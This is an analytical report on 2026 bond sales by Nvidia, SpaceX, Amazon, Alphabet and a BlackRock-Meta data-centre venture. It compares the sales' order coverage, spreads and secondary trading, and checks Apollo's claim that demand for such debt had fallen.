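Nvidia had little need for the money from its bond sale, its first since 2021, when it raised $5 billion. According to *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (Azhar, Bautzer and Kachwala, 2026), the main purpose was to establish a liquid benchmark for the company's cost of credit. Investors can use the price of large, frequently traded bonds as a reference the next time a company borrows. Nvidia increased the sale from $20 billion but capped it at $25 billion to keep its spreads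 low.

The timing also helped Nvidia's sale. The United States and Iran had just announced a framework deal to end their war, and spreads on investment-grade bonds had fallen to their lowest since early February (Mealha, 2026, *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021*). Orders covered the sale 3.4 times, much less than one might expect for a rare sale by a cash-rich AA borrower in such a market.

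The low spread probably did much to limit demand for Nvidia's bonds. Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $25B bond deal sends investors a clear signal* (2026) puts the spread on the longest ones at about 65 basis points. Alphabet had paid almost as much in February to borrow for only 10 years. Nvidia's bonds were safe but paid little, so they appealed less to investors who wanted extra yield, and Nvidia did not need to satisfy those investors.

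The sale's larger size explains some of the remaining fall in coverage, since the same $85 billion of orders would have covered the original $20 billion 4.3 times. Azhar and colleagues also report that the sale surprised investors and that most of the demand was domestic, so some foreign buyers may not have had time to take part.

Many investors also already owned a lot of technology bonds. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* calculated that technology companies had sold almost 35% of the dollar bonds issued so far in 2026. A fund that limits its exposure to AI may have had little room left for Nvidia's bonds, however safe they were. This could also explain why the peak order books for Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX were so similar even though their finances were very different, but three sales are too few to establish that.

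Even at its peak, Nvidia's coverage was below the average for final books on investment-grade deals, which had been about 4 times in 2026. GlobalCapital gives the book as $80 billion. If that is the final figure, Nvidia lost about 6% of its orders and finished at 3.2 times. The orders were still enough to sell the bonds at a low spread, and the Miami Herald article described them as a sign of high confidence in Nvidia.

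By 26 June, spreads on the 20-year and 30-year bonds had widened by about 8 basis points since the sale, so the 30-year lost a little over 1% relative to government bonds.

### SpaceX, 23 June

SpaceX had just raised $86 billion in the largest share flotation in history, and held $100.8 billion of cash on 19 June. It sold the bonds mainly to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a temporary loan it had taken out in March before selling shares, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). Its shares fell by more than 16% the day before the bond sale.

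All three main rating agencies rated SpaceX investment grade, but only in the BBB range. Their main concern was how fast it was spending. SpaceX spent $14.1 billion more than it brought in during 2025, and Michael Leshock of KeyBanc Capital Markets estimated the gap could reach $28 billion in 2026. S&P expected the company to keep burning cash through 2030. Fitch also called SpaceX's dependence on Elon Musk a "key rating constraint".

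Investors responded by favouring the shortest bonds. Demand was strongest for the 5-year notes, while the 20-year and 30-year bonds lost the most orders during the sale. SpaceX sold few of the long bonds. Lane (2026), in *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation*, lists these tranches:

| Maturity | Bonds sold | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year, due 2031 | $7.0bn | 5.35% |
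| 7-year, due 2033 | $6.0bn | 5.65% |
| 10-year, due 2036 | $6.0bn | 5.875% |
| 20-year, due 2046 | $2.5bn | 6.6% |
| 30-year, due 2056 | $3.5bn | 6.65% |

Bonds of 20 years or longer made up 24% of the sale, compared with 40% of Oracle's in February, although both borrowers were rated BBB.

SpaceX's cash explains much of the preference. If SpaceX uses $28 billion a year, as Leshock estimates, its $100.8 billion would last until early 2030, and it could cut its investments or sell more shares if it ran short. Someone who lends until 2031 therefore depends much less on the success of its AI business than someone who lends until 2056. The long-term lender also gets little reward for taking that risk. "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't," Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Treasury & Risk.

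These doubts raised SpaceX's borrowing cost. Its 10-year bond priced at a spread of 140 basis points, about 40 more than the average for BBB companies. The banks had cut the spread by about 25 basis points during the sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026), and the whole deal lost about 19% of its orders. The cut and the loss of orders were both almost exactly average for Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample. Final coverage was low because the peak book was small for a sale of this size, not because an unusual number of investors left.

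By late Thursday 25 June, two days after the sale, investors in the bonds had paper losses of roughly $305 million relative to government bonds, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). That is 1.2% of the $25 billion sold, or about what they would lose if every tranche's spread widened by 17 basis points.

The 30-year bond did worst. One large dealer quoted it at up to 28 basis points above its issue spread of 175, which reversed essentially all of the tightening during the sale. At that quote, the bond had lost about 3.6% of its value, or around $125 million on $3.5 billion of bonds. That was two-fifths of the total loss, although the bond made up only a seventh of the deal.

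Traders told Bloomberg that the fall suggested "fast-money accounts" had bought the bonds to resell them for a quick profit. These investors, such as hedge funds, hold bonds for days or weeks, while insurers and pension funds may keep them for years. SpaceX's shares had been largely stable since the bonds priced, so there was no obvious new bad news about the company to explain the fall, which gives the traders' idea some support.

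But the traders inferred who had sold from how quickly the price fell, not from records of who had received the bonds. A later Bloomberg account, reposted by Webull, drew a similar inference from the same weakness. Bloomberg's original story also gave a more technical possible cause, that hedge funds were covering or hedging short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. Trzcinka blamed the earlier fall in the shares, the increase in the size of the sale and uncertainty about how to price such an unusual company.

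Long-term investors could also have caused the selling by ordering more bonds than they wanted. If they had ordered four times what they wanted, in line with the year's average coverage, final coverage of 2.9 times would have left them with about $1.37 of bonds for each $1 they wanted, and they would have had a reason to sell the excess at once.

Short-term traders probably resold some of the bonds, as they do after most large sales, but there is no good evidence that this caused most of the fall. A simpler explanation fits the weakness of the 30-year bond at least as well: too few investors wanted to lend to SpaceX for that long at 175 basis points.

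### Borrowing outside the dollar market

Alphabet and Amazon sold no dollar bonds between April and June. They borrowed the equivalent of about $34 billion in four other currencies instead.

| Sale | Bonds sold | Value in US dollars | Orders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, euros, 5 May | €9bn | $10.5bn | over €18.3bn | 2.0 times |
| Alphabet, Canadian dollars, early May | C$8.5bn | $6.2bn | over C$20bn | 2.4 times |
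| Amazon, Swiss francs, 12 May | CHF2.82bn | $3.6bn | – | – |
| Alphabet, yen, 15 May | ¥576.5bn | $3.6bn | – | – |
| Amazon, Canadian dollars, 8 June | C$14bn | $10.0bn | over C$28bn | 2.0 times |

As with Alphabet's February sales, one motive was to avoid overwhelming the dollar market. In Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo*, JPMorgan's John Servidea said that using several currencies preserved "scarcity value in the US market". In the same article, Teddy Hodgson of Morgan Stanley also saw competition between the borrowers as a motive. He did not think any of them had exhausted the US market, but a company that kept borrowing only there might eventually saturate it and find that its rivals had already built a following among investors abroad.

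Cost was another motive, though it is harder to assess. A company that borrows euros can turn the debt into dollars with a swap, a contract to exchange payments in one currency for payments in another. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026) reports that this costs less than borrowing dollars directly, because of the difference in interest rates. But lower European rates would not normally be enough to produce a saving, since the price of the swap offsets most of the difference. Amazon's Swiss franc bonds also had clearly wider spreads than its dollar bonds, according to Sven Wagner of the Swiss fund manager Swisscanto, which leaves less room for a saving.

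Each market also had its own buyers. European and Swiss insurers and pension funds want long bonds from safe companies, and banks and utilities make up much of their home markets. Japanese investors wanted yield, and Alphabet's 10-year yen bond paid 3.189%, about half a percentage point more than the Japanese government's. Fukase reported in *Alphabet sells biggest yen bond on record by foreign issuer* that Taketoshi Tsuchiya of Fujiwara Capital contrasted this demand with "signs of fatigue" in the United States.

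Canada's main bond index began including foreign companies' bonds in 2025, so funds that track it had a reason to buy them. Investors in Canada also expected more than C$20 billion of interest payments in the first half of June, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record*, and Amazon's sale gave them somewhere to reinvest the money.

However, these buyers did not place especially large orders. Alphabet's euro book had reached €25.2 billion earlier in the day, when the banks were offering about 40 basis points more than its existing bonds paid, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). After the banks cut that premium to 8.8 basis points, investors withdrew more than a quarter of the orders. In Canada, Amazon's banks could cut the spread on the 30-year bond by only about 5 basis points. The sale was big enough to widen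 the spreads of other Canadian corporate bonds by up to 3 basis points.

Hyperscalers still kept a lot of supply out of the dollar market by selling abroad. Aviva Investors counted roughly $170 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2026 up to 26 June, of which $107 billion were in dollars. That leaves about $63 billion, or 37%, in other currencies. The non-dollar share rose from about a quarter in the first three months to 58% between April and June, when Meta's was the only hyperscaler sale in dollars.

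American investors still had a lot of new debt to absorb, though, because Nvidia and SpaceX sold $50 billion of dollar bonds in June, more than Alphabet and Amazon had sold abroad in the whole quarter. By the day of SpaceX's sale, companies had sold $175 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds that month, already a record for June.

Bankers thought the dollar market still had room. Scott Schulte of Barclays told Reuters that AI companies made up a high share of new bonds but still a very low share of all the bonds in the main indices (*Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars*, 2026). Bryn Jones of Rathbones Asset Management disagreed a few weeks later, in a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). He said the companies had gone abroad because the dollar market "can't absorb it".

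Schulte's argument shows that investors could eventually own many more of these bonds, but not that they could buy them as quickly as the companies wanted to sell. A fund may be far below its limit on technology bonds, but once it has spent the month's new cash, it has to sell something else to buy more. Jones's claim goes too far in the other direction, since Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX all found buyers for $25 billion of dollar bonds in under eight weeks.

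## Why were the two July sales covered only 1.6 times?

Amazon sold $25 billion of dollar bonds on 7 July 2026, two weeks after SpaceX's sale, and had orders for only 1.6 times that amount at pricing. Later in the month Sopaipilla Investor, a company linked to the asset manager BlackRock, sold $12.55 billion of bonds to finance a data centre for Meta. It also received orders for 1.6 times the amount sold.

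Amazon's orders covered its sale 2.5 times at their peak, but investors withdrew a third of them when the banks cut the spread. Sopaipilla's banks never cut the spread and offered a yield more common on junk bonds throughout, but reported orders still covered the sale only 1.6 times.

### Amazon, 7 July

Amazon's spending on data centres had used up nearly all its spare cash. Fortune reported that its free cash flow over the latest 12 months was $1.2 billion, down from $25.9 billion a year earlier. Its cloud business pays for land, power and chips between six months and two years before they earn a profit, so fast growth reduces free cash flow further at first.

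The banks set out to sell at least $25 billion of Amazon bonds in up to eight tranches. Initial price talk on the longest bond, a 40-year, was a spread of about 145 basis points, and The Edge Singapore reported that the sale could grow if demand was strong. Orders peaked at $62 billion. The banks then cut the 40-year spread to 125 basis points, and the book shrank to almost $41 billion. The sale stayed at $25 billion, although Amazon had enlarged both of its previous dollar sales.

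All eight tranches priced below their initial price talk. *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026) lists the final terms:

| Tranche | Bonds sold | Final spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-year floating | $0.75bn | 58 over SOFR, a short-term interest rate |
| 3-year fixed | $3.5bn | 40 |
| 5-year | $4.25bn | 55 |
| 7-year | $3.0bn | 70 |
| 10-year | $4.5bn | 80 |
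| 20-year | $2.75bn | 100 |
| 30-year | $4.0bn | 110 |
| 40-year | $2.25bn | 125 |

The drop in orders gives a rough idea of the price at which investors would buy. They ordered up to $62 billion across the whole deal when the 40-year bond offered a spread of 145 basis points, but only $41 billion at 125. The other $21 billion came from investors who wanted a higher spread than Amazon would pay, or who had ordered more than they wanted and cut back as others left.

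In July, Amazon lost about 1.7% of its peak orders per basis point of tightening. That is the same rate as in November, more than twice the average in Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample, and about seven times the rate in March. At that sample's average rate, the final book would have been about $53 billion, or 2.1 times the bonds sold. The banks had a little room left when they stopped. Another 15 basis points of tightening at the July pace would have left only enough orders to cover the sale once, and individual tranches might have run short sooner.

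Amazon's November and July sales both included a 40-year bond, so their spreads can be compared. In November, Amazon had about $40 billion of orders left when that bond's spread was 85 basis points. In July it had almost the same amount left, but at a spread of 125. Investors would order about as many dollars of Amazon bonds as before only at a higher spread, and Amazon was selling $25 billion of bonds instead of $15 billion.

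The opening terms were already generous. Hoffman (2026) pointed out in *Amazon returns to the bond market* that price talk on the longest bond was higher than in March, even though spreads for blue-chip borrowers had fallen since then. The comparison must be between bonds of similar maturity, because the 50-year bond Amazon sold in March opened at 155.

Even after the cut, Amazon paid 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune. Ashworth estimated an average of about 10 basis points for March, though that covered all maturities. An extra 20 basis points on the $6.25 billion of 30-year and 40-year bonds costs Amazon $12.5 million a year.

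Some investors dropped out of Amazon's sale even though the new bonds paid about 20 basis points more than its existing ones. The existing bonds were also getting cheaper, as spreads on hyperscaler bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day. If Bank of America measured the extra yield against prices from before the announcement, the advantage of the new long bonds had shrunk to between 3 and 15 basis points by the end of the day. The spread on the new 10-year bond widened by up to 7 basis points in the following days, so some investors who had dropped out could have bought it for less than those who stayed.

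Amazon's final coverage fell from 3.2 times in March to 1.6 in July. A little more than half of the fall came from a smaller peak order book relative to the size of the sale, and the rest from losing a larger share of those orders. If Amazon had lost only 6% of its peak orders in July, as it did in March, final coverage would have been 2.3 times.

### An unexpected sale and a promise to stop

The peak book may have been small partly because investors had not expected Amazon's sale. Bank of America called it a "surprise", and MUFG's *Key Drivers of the Widening in Big Tech USD Credit* (2026) lists unexpected timing, alongside record volumes, among the reasons spreads on technology bonds had widened. Amazon had sold bonds in Canada only a month earlier. It also came to market a few weeks before its quarterly results, whereas Meta had launched its April sale the day after publishing its own.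 Investors who had just bought $50 billion of bonds from Nvidia and SpaceX had little warning to set cash aside for Amazon.

Banks have reasons to keep such sales quiet. Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at DoubleLine, said a bank preparing a $20 billion deal would not usually raise its public forecast for the week's bond sales. Doing so would reveal its involvement, and investors might sell other bonds in advance. Her comments appear in *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting by 李. Secrecy protects the price until the announcement, but the whole adjustment then happens while the banks are collecting orders.

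Amazon tried to reassure investors about future bond supply. People familiar with the sale said it completed Amazon's dollar funding needs for 2026 and that any more dollar bonds would be "opportunistic", according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reported more broadly that Amazon did not plan to borrow again that year at all. The narrower version was correct, since Amazon sold £4.25 billion of sterling bonds in September, according to *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale* (Bahceli, 2026).

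A similar message had worked well for Oracle in February, but Oracle gave it the day before its sale. Investors heard about the end of Amazon's dollar borrowing at the same time as they heard about $25 billion of bonds they had not expected.

Amazon also could not promise anything about its competitors' bond sales. One investor told GlobalCapital that buyers were increasingly willing to wait for cheaper bonds in future deals. Buyers might now have to wait until 2027 for another Amazon sale in dollars, but a fund that would accept any highly rated technology bond could expect one from another company much sooner.

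### How the El Paso bond works

Sopaipilla's bond pays for most of a 1-gigawatt data centre campus under construction in El Paso, Texas. The campus should start operating in 2028. BlackRock's funds own 80% of the venture that is building it and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta (2026). The venture expects to spend about $14 billion on buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections.

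Meta puts in land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion and receives about $1 billion back, a net contribution of about $1.3 billion. BlackRock puts in $4.9 billion of cash at the start. Those amounts are close to the 80/20 split, and the two owners will pay the remaining costs in the same proportions.

Sopaipilla Investor, which holds BlackRock's 80% stake, borrowed the money by selling bonds. It has no large business of its own to repay them with. Meta will rent the whole campus, and its payments will cover the interest and gradually repay the principal by November 2048. *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (Gambale and Barbuscia) compares this to a project finance loan, in which lenders rely on the income from one project.

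The bonds raised more than BlackRock's roughly $11.2 billion share of the building costs. The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026) reports that Sopaipilla also expects $1.3 billion of equity and $300 million of interest income, for a total of about $14.1 billion. That total exceeds BlackRock's share by almost $3 billion, or about three years of interest on the bonds. The extra money will probably pay bondholders until the campus opens and Meta's rent begins.

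Meta has not committed to rent the campus for as long as the bonds last. Its first lease runs for only four years, and Meta has four options to extend it, up to a total of 20 years. If Meta left after four years, Sopaipilla would still owe most of the bond debt.

A residual value guarantee covers much of this risk. Meta guarantees that the campus will be worth at least a set amount, which starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. Suppose Meta left when the guaranteed value was $11 billion and the campus was worth $7 billion. If the guarantee's conditions were met, Meta would have to pay the $4 billion difference. The guarantee applies during the first 16 years of the lease. Meta can decline to renew after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, so the guarantee covers every point at which it could leave early.

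The arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet and lets Meta reconsider every four years how much computing capacity it needs. The rating agency S&P gave the bond a preliminary rating of A+, one notch below Meta's own. It considered the bond's credit quality close to Meta's because Meta takes on so much of the risk during and after construction, but rated it lower because bondholders have no direct claim on the data centre. Fitch expected to rate the bond AA-.

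The bond may also be harder to resell. Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026) describes it as a 144A bond, an unregistered type that only large institutions can buy. Its principal shrinks over time, and it comes from a company that few fund managers had heard of before July. These features reduce the number of possible buyers even if the credit risk is low.

Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) identifies a different problem, that AI chips last only about three to five years while the bonds last for more than 20. This matters less here because the venture's $14 billion pays for the buildings and long-lived equipment, not the chips. The chips could still affect bondholders indirectly, if newer ones need a different kind of building or Meta decides it needs fewer chips. The short lease is a more direct mismatch with the bonds'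 long term, and the guarantee exists largely to deal with it.

### A 7.5% yield and few orders

Sopaipilla's banks, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, spent several days on the sale. They began marketing $12.3 billion of bonds in the week of 20 July, with price talk of 287.5 basis points. The timing was poor because Alphabet had raised its forecast for capital spending that week, which revived doubts about whether AI investment would pay off, and oil prices had jumped as the war in Iran escalated.

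Orders had reached $20 billion by Friday 24 July, Bloomberg reported in Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields*. The banks made the sale slightly larger but left the spread at 287.5 basis points instead of tightening it as usual.

The final yield was 7.534%. Meta had sold 40-year bonds in April at a spread of 147 basis points, about half of Sopaipilla's. Even SpaceX, with a rating in the BBB range, had paid a spread of 175 basis points on its 30-year bond in June. A one-notch difference in credit rating cannot explain a gap that large. Investors wanted a lot of extra yield because the structure was unfamiliar, the bond might be hard to sell, and this was yet another large AI deal in a bad week.

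The best comparison is with the bonds that financed another Meta data centre, in Louisiana. Beignet Investor, a company set up for that project, sold about $27 billion of bonds due in 2049 in October 2025. The structure was nearly identical, with Blue Owl Capital in BlackRock's role. Those bonds priced at a spread of 225 basis points and a yield of 6.581%. The El Paso bonds, sold nine months later, priced at a spread 62.5 basis points wider.

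Most of that increase was specific to the new sale. Sopaipilla's bond yielded about 40 basis points more than Beignet's on the same day, so Beignet's spread had risen by only about 20 basis points since October. There was no obvious difference in risk between El Paso and Louisiana that would justify the other 40. The extra yield seems to be mainly what investors required to take another $12.55 billion at once.

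The Louisiana bond rose above 110 cents on the dollar within days of its sale, which gave the bond manager Pimco a paper profit of roughly $2 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta's data center debt* (2025). But by late July 2026 it yielded about 7.1%, more than its original rate of interest, so it must have been trading below face value. Investors considering the El Paso bond knew that anyone who had bought the Louisiana bond near its peak had lost more than a tenth of the price.

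Pimco bought about $18 billion of the Louisiana bonds when they priced, two-thirds of the total. Quartz (2026) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Because two investors took so much of the sale, a coverage ratio for it would be a poor benchmark for El Paso, and the yields are a better comparison.

Some investors may also have felt that they already owned enough Meta debt. 李 reports that during its April sale, Meta told investors it would not sell more bonds until at least the fourth quarter. Meta did not break that promise when Sopaipilla sold its bond, because Meta was not the borrower. But the bond is repaid from Meta's rent, so a fund that limits how much it depends on any one company would probably count it towards its limit for Meta.

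### Why the El Paso bond rose

The bond's spread fell from 287.5 basis points to around 260 in early trading on Monday 27 July. That raised its price by perhaps 2%, or about $250 million across the whole issue. SpaceX's bonds, by contrast, had fallen in price straight after their sale.

One explanation is that the banks chose buyers who were unlikely to sell. According to 李's summary and 中财网's *AI债务消化不良 华尔街调整债券发行策略* (2026), they deliberately gave more of the bonds to pension funds and insurers and fewer to short-term traders. Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds* explains that data centre bonds of this kind are designed to appeal to long-term holders like these.

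Low coverage limits how selective a bank can be. With $20 billion of orders for $12.55 billion of bonds, the banks could turn away at most $7.45 billion, or 37% of the orders. With orders worth five times the sale, they could have turned away 80%. If few traders ended up with the El Paso bonds, it was most likely because few had placed large orders.

The high yield is enough to explain the rise. The new bond yielded 40 basis points more than a nearly identical one, and that gap narrowed by about 27 basis points in early trading. The choice of buyers may also have helped by keeping early sellers away, but one sale isn't enough to separate the two effects.

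Investors probably also padded their orders less than in the February sales, because they expected less competition for the bonds. If the $20 billion of orders was mostly real demand, buyers received only about 63% of the bonds they wanted, and some would have bought more once trading began. Orders of 1.6 times the amount sold can therefore leave more buyers unsatisfied than padded orders of 3 times.

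### The same coverage at different prices

| | Amazon, 7 July | Sopaipilla, late July |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold | $25bn | $12.55bn |
| S&P rating | AA | A+ (preliminary) |
| Longest maturity | 2066 | 2048 |
| Opening spread on the longest bond | 145 basis points | 287.5 |
| Final spread on the longest bond | 125 basis points | 287.5 |
| Peak coverage | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Final coverage | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
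| Early trading | 10-year spread up to 7 basis points wider | spread about 27 basis points tighter |

Sopaipilla's peak and final coverage are the same in the table because Bloomberg reported only one order total, $20 billion. The spread was not cut, so investors had little reason to withdraw their orders.

If Amazon's banks had left every tranche at the opening spread, coverage would have stayed close to 2.5 times. But if every spread fell by 20 basis points, as the 40-year tranche's did, the cut saved Amazon about $50 million a year, which was worth much more to the company than a fuller order book.

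Sopaipilla had less room than Amazon to lower its yield. If its investors had been as sensitive to price as Amazon's, a cut of 20 basis points would have reduced the book to about $13.2 billion, barely enough to cover the sale. The price rise in early trading on Monday suggests that some buyers would have accepted a lower yield, and a spread of 260 basis points would have saved BlackRock's company about $35 million in the first year. But Monday's buyers had to absorb only the bonds that others were selling, while the banks had to find buyers for all $12.55 billion.

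## How large was the fall when every sale is measured the same way?

Coverage of hyperscalers' dollar bond sales fell by 51% between February and July 2026 when measured by peak orders, and by roughly 60% when measured by the orders left at pricing. Most of the fall that Apollo reported, from nearly 5 times to below 2, therefore remains when both months are measured the same way. But the July figure comes from a single sale by Amazon, which sold no dollar bonds in February.

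### What Apollo counted

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, published the two figures on 15 July in a note of a few lines with a chart. Apollo cites Bloomberg as its data source and calculates the ratio for "an initial debt offering tranche". Slok does not say which borrowers or currencies he included, whether the orders are peak or final, or how he averages several sales in one month.

"Initial" probably means the first sale of a bond, not later trading. "Tranche" could mean one maturity or the whole deal, but the choice makes little difference to the final coverage of the sales at either end of the period. Oracle's eight tranches in February finished between 4.0 and 4.6 times covered, and their simple average was 4.3 times, the same as for the whole sale.

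Coverage varied a little more across Amazon's July tranches. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026), which looks only at bonds of 20 years or longer, reports coverage as low as 1.4 times for Amazon's sale. If Amazon's three longest tranches were all covered 1.4 times, the shorter ones together were covered 1.8 times. 后's *测试市场极限！美国6家超大型AI企业今年狂发2400亿美元债券，为何遇冷* (2026) reports that orders for the 5-year bond were about 20% larger than orders for the 30-year, which also suggests a moderate gap.

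Amazon's sale was almost certainly the only dollar sale behind Apollo's July figure. MUFG's *Scale Capital Issuance Extending Duration* (2026) ranks the largest dollar bond sales by technology companies up to 8 July, and only one of them took place that month. The ranking leaves out sales below about $18 billion, so it could miss a smaller one. The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering* helps to rule out another large sale, since it names Amazon as July's most active corporate issuer based on this sale alone. The bond for Meta's El Paso data centre came too late for Slok's note, as Proximo's *BlackRock closes $12.5bn US data centre bond* (2026) is dated 28 July, almost two weeks after the note.

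Apollo has a commercial interest in how AI companies borrow, which is a good reason to check its figures against other reports of the same sales. It describes itself as "a key financing partner for some of the most innovative sectors". A firm that arranges private financing can win business when public bond sales become harder, and a firm that buys bonds earns more when spreads widen. *How AI-Related Funding Will Reshape Credit Markets*, from Apollo's chief economist's office, describes AI spending as "quickly becoming a financing event" and cites forecasts that it will total more than $2.7 trillion from 2025 to 2029.

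### The dollar sales side by side

Coverage in the table is orders divided by the amount sold, except in the last column, where it is peak orders divided by the amount the banks first set out to sell.

| Sale in 2026 | First target | Sold | Peak coverage | Final coverage | Peak orders against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2 February | $20–25bn | $25bn | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.2–6.5 |
| Alphabet, 9 February | about $15bn | $20bn | just over 5 | missing | 6.7 |
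| Amazon, 10 March | $25–30bn | $37bn | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.2–5.0 |
| Meta, 30 April | $20–25bn | $25bn | 3.8 | missing | 3.8–4.8 |
| Nvidia, 15 June | $20bn | $25bn | 3.4 | missing | 4.3 |
| SpaceX, 23 June | at least $20bn | $25bn | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Amazon, 7 July | at least $25bn | $25bn | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Sopaipilla, late July | $12.3bn | $12.55bn | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Sopaipilla's two figures are based on the same order total. Nvidia's final coverage was 3.2 times if the order book GlobalCapital reported was the final one.

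February had two dollar sales, Oracle's and Alphabet's. Together they drew peak orders of about $229 billion for $45 billion of bonds, or 5.1 times the amount sold. Their combined final coverage is less certain, but it was at most 4.7 times, because Alphabet's final book was no larger than $101 billion. If Alphabet lost orders at the average rate in Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample, combined final coverage was 4.2 times.

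| Orders counted | February | July (Amazon) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in both months | 5.1 | 2.5 | 51% |
| Final in both months | 4.2–4.7 | 1.6 | 61–65% |
| Peak in February, final in July | 5.1 | 1.6 | 68% |

Slok must have used final orders for July, since peak orders would have given 2.5 times and he reports less than 2. His February figure of "nearly 5" fits final orders, which give at most 4.7, slightly better than peak orders, which give 5.1. He may well have used final orders throughout, although rounding or a different set of sales could also explain the February figure.

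The fall is large even if Alphabet lost an unusually high share of its peak orders. If it lost half, as Amazon did in November 2025, final coverage for February would be 3.5 times and the fall to July would still be 53%.

The two measures differ more on when the fall happened. On peak orders, almost two-thirds of it came by Amazon's March sale and the rest with Amazon's July sale. On final orders, the drop from SpaceX's 2.9 times to Amazon's 1.6 in July was about as large as the one between February and March. July therefore looks like a much sharper break on final orders than on peak orders.

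### Peak orders for one sale, final orders for another

Several news reports compared Amazon's March and July sales using a different measure for each. Ma (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* that orders had fallen from 3.2 times the bonds on offer in March to 2.5 times in July. The March figure is based on the final order book, while the July figure is based on peak orders.

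Murugaboopathy (2026) mixed the measures the other way round in a Reuters story of 29 July, comparing 3.4 times in March with 1.6 in July. Those figures came from research reports compiled by AlphaSense, a financial data company. The Swiss bank UBS had made the same comparison in a report two days earlier. GlobalCapital used final orders for both figures, 3.2 and 1.6.

All four possible comparisons are below, calculated from the order totals.

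| | July peak (2.5) | July final (1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| March peak (3.4) | down 27% | down 52% (Reuters, UBS) |
| March final (3.2) | down 23% (Fortune) | down 49% (GlobalCapital) |

Fortune's comparison slightly understates the fall and Reuters' slightly overstates it. The errors are small because Amazon lost only 6% of its peak orders in March. The choice between peak and final orders matters far more for July. Amazon's coverage fell by about a quarter if both sales are measured by peak orders, and by about half if both are measured by final orders.

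Mixing peak and final orders would have distorted the result much more with Amazon's sale of November 2025 as the starting point, because half of that sale's orders disappeared. Its coverage was 5.3 times at the peak and 2.7 times in the final book. From November to July, coverage fell 53% on peak orders and 39% on final orders. Comparing November's final coverage with July's peak gives a fall of only 7%, while comparing November's peak with July's final coverage gives 69%.

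Amazon's final coverage rose from 2.7 times in November to 3.2 times in March before halving in July, so the decline was not steady if November is included. Its peak coverage fell from November to March and again from March to July.

### Enlarged sales

A company that responds to strong demand by borrowing more has lower coverage than one that turns the extra money away. The clearest case is Amazon's March sale, where peak orders of $126 billion were 5 times the $25 billion at the bottom of its first target, but only 3.4 times the $37 billion it sold. Coverage of 5 times would have matched that of Oracle and Alphabet in February.

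About a quarter of the fall in coverage between February and June came from larger increases in deal size in June. The banks set out to sell $40 billion of bonds for Oracle and Alphabet in February, using the top of Oracle's target range, and at least $40 billion for Nvidia and SpaceX in June. Peak orders fell from 5.7 times those targets to 4.4 times, or by 24%. Measured against the amounts sold, they fell from 5.1 times to 3.5 times, or by 31%.

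Amazon enlarged its March sale, which lowered that sale's coverage ratio, but in July it sold only the $25 billion it had first sought. Measured against the first targets, Amazon's peak coverage fell from between 4.2 and 5.0 times in March to 2.5 times in July. That is a drop of 41% to 50%, compared with 27% when measured against the amounts sold. Orders in dollars also fell by more than coverage did, with peak orders down 51% and final orders down 66%.

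However, targets are a poor basis for comparing a whole series of sales. Banks can announce a low target to make a sale look popular, and "at least $25 billion" doesn't specify how much the company hopes to raise. Orders also depend on the size of the sale. Funds that track a bond index need more of a company's bonds when it sells more, and investors who expect a large sale may order more from the start. So a $25 billion Amazon sale in March would probably have drawn somewhat less than $126 billion in orders.

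### Which sales belong in the series

For Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone, peak coverage fell from 5.1 times in February to 3.4 in March, rose to 3.8 in April and fell to 2.5 in July. None of the four sold dollar bonds in May or June. Adding Nvidia and SpaceX gives a June figure of 3.5 times, which makes the drop to July look more sudden.

Analysts differ on which companies count as hyperscalers. MUFG's total of more than $200 billion of large hyperscaler bond sales in 2026 includes Nvidia, SpaceX and Salesforce, a business-software company that sold $25 billion of bonds in March. Average coverage for March based on MUFG's list would therefore combine Salesforce's coverage with Amazon's.

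Including project companies mainly affects the July figures. Adding Sopaipilla's bond to Amazon's lowers July's size-weighted peak coverage from 2.5 times to 2.2 and leaves final coverage at 1.6. The fall in peak coverage since February then grows from 51% to 57%. But Sopaipilla's bond differed from the others in so many ways that it is better left out of a comparison of ordinary corporate sales.

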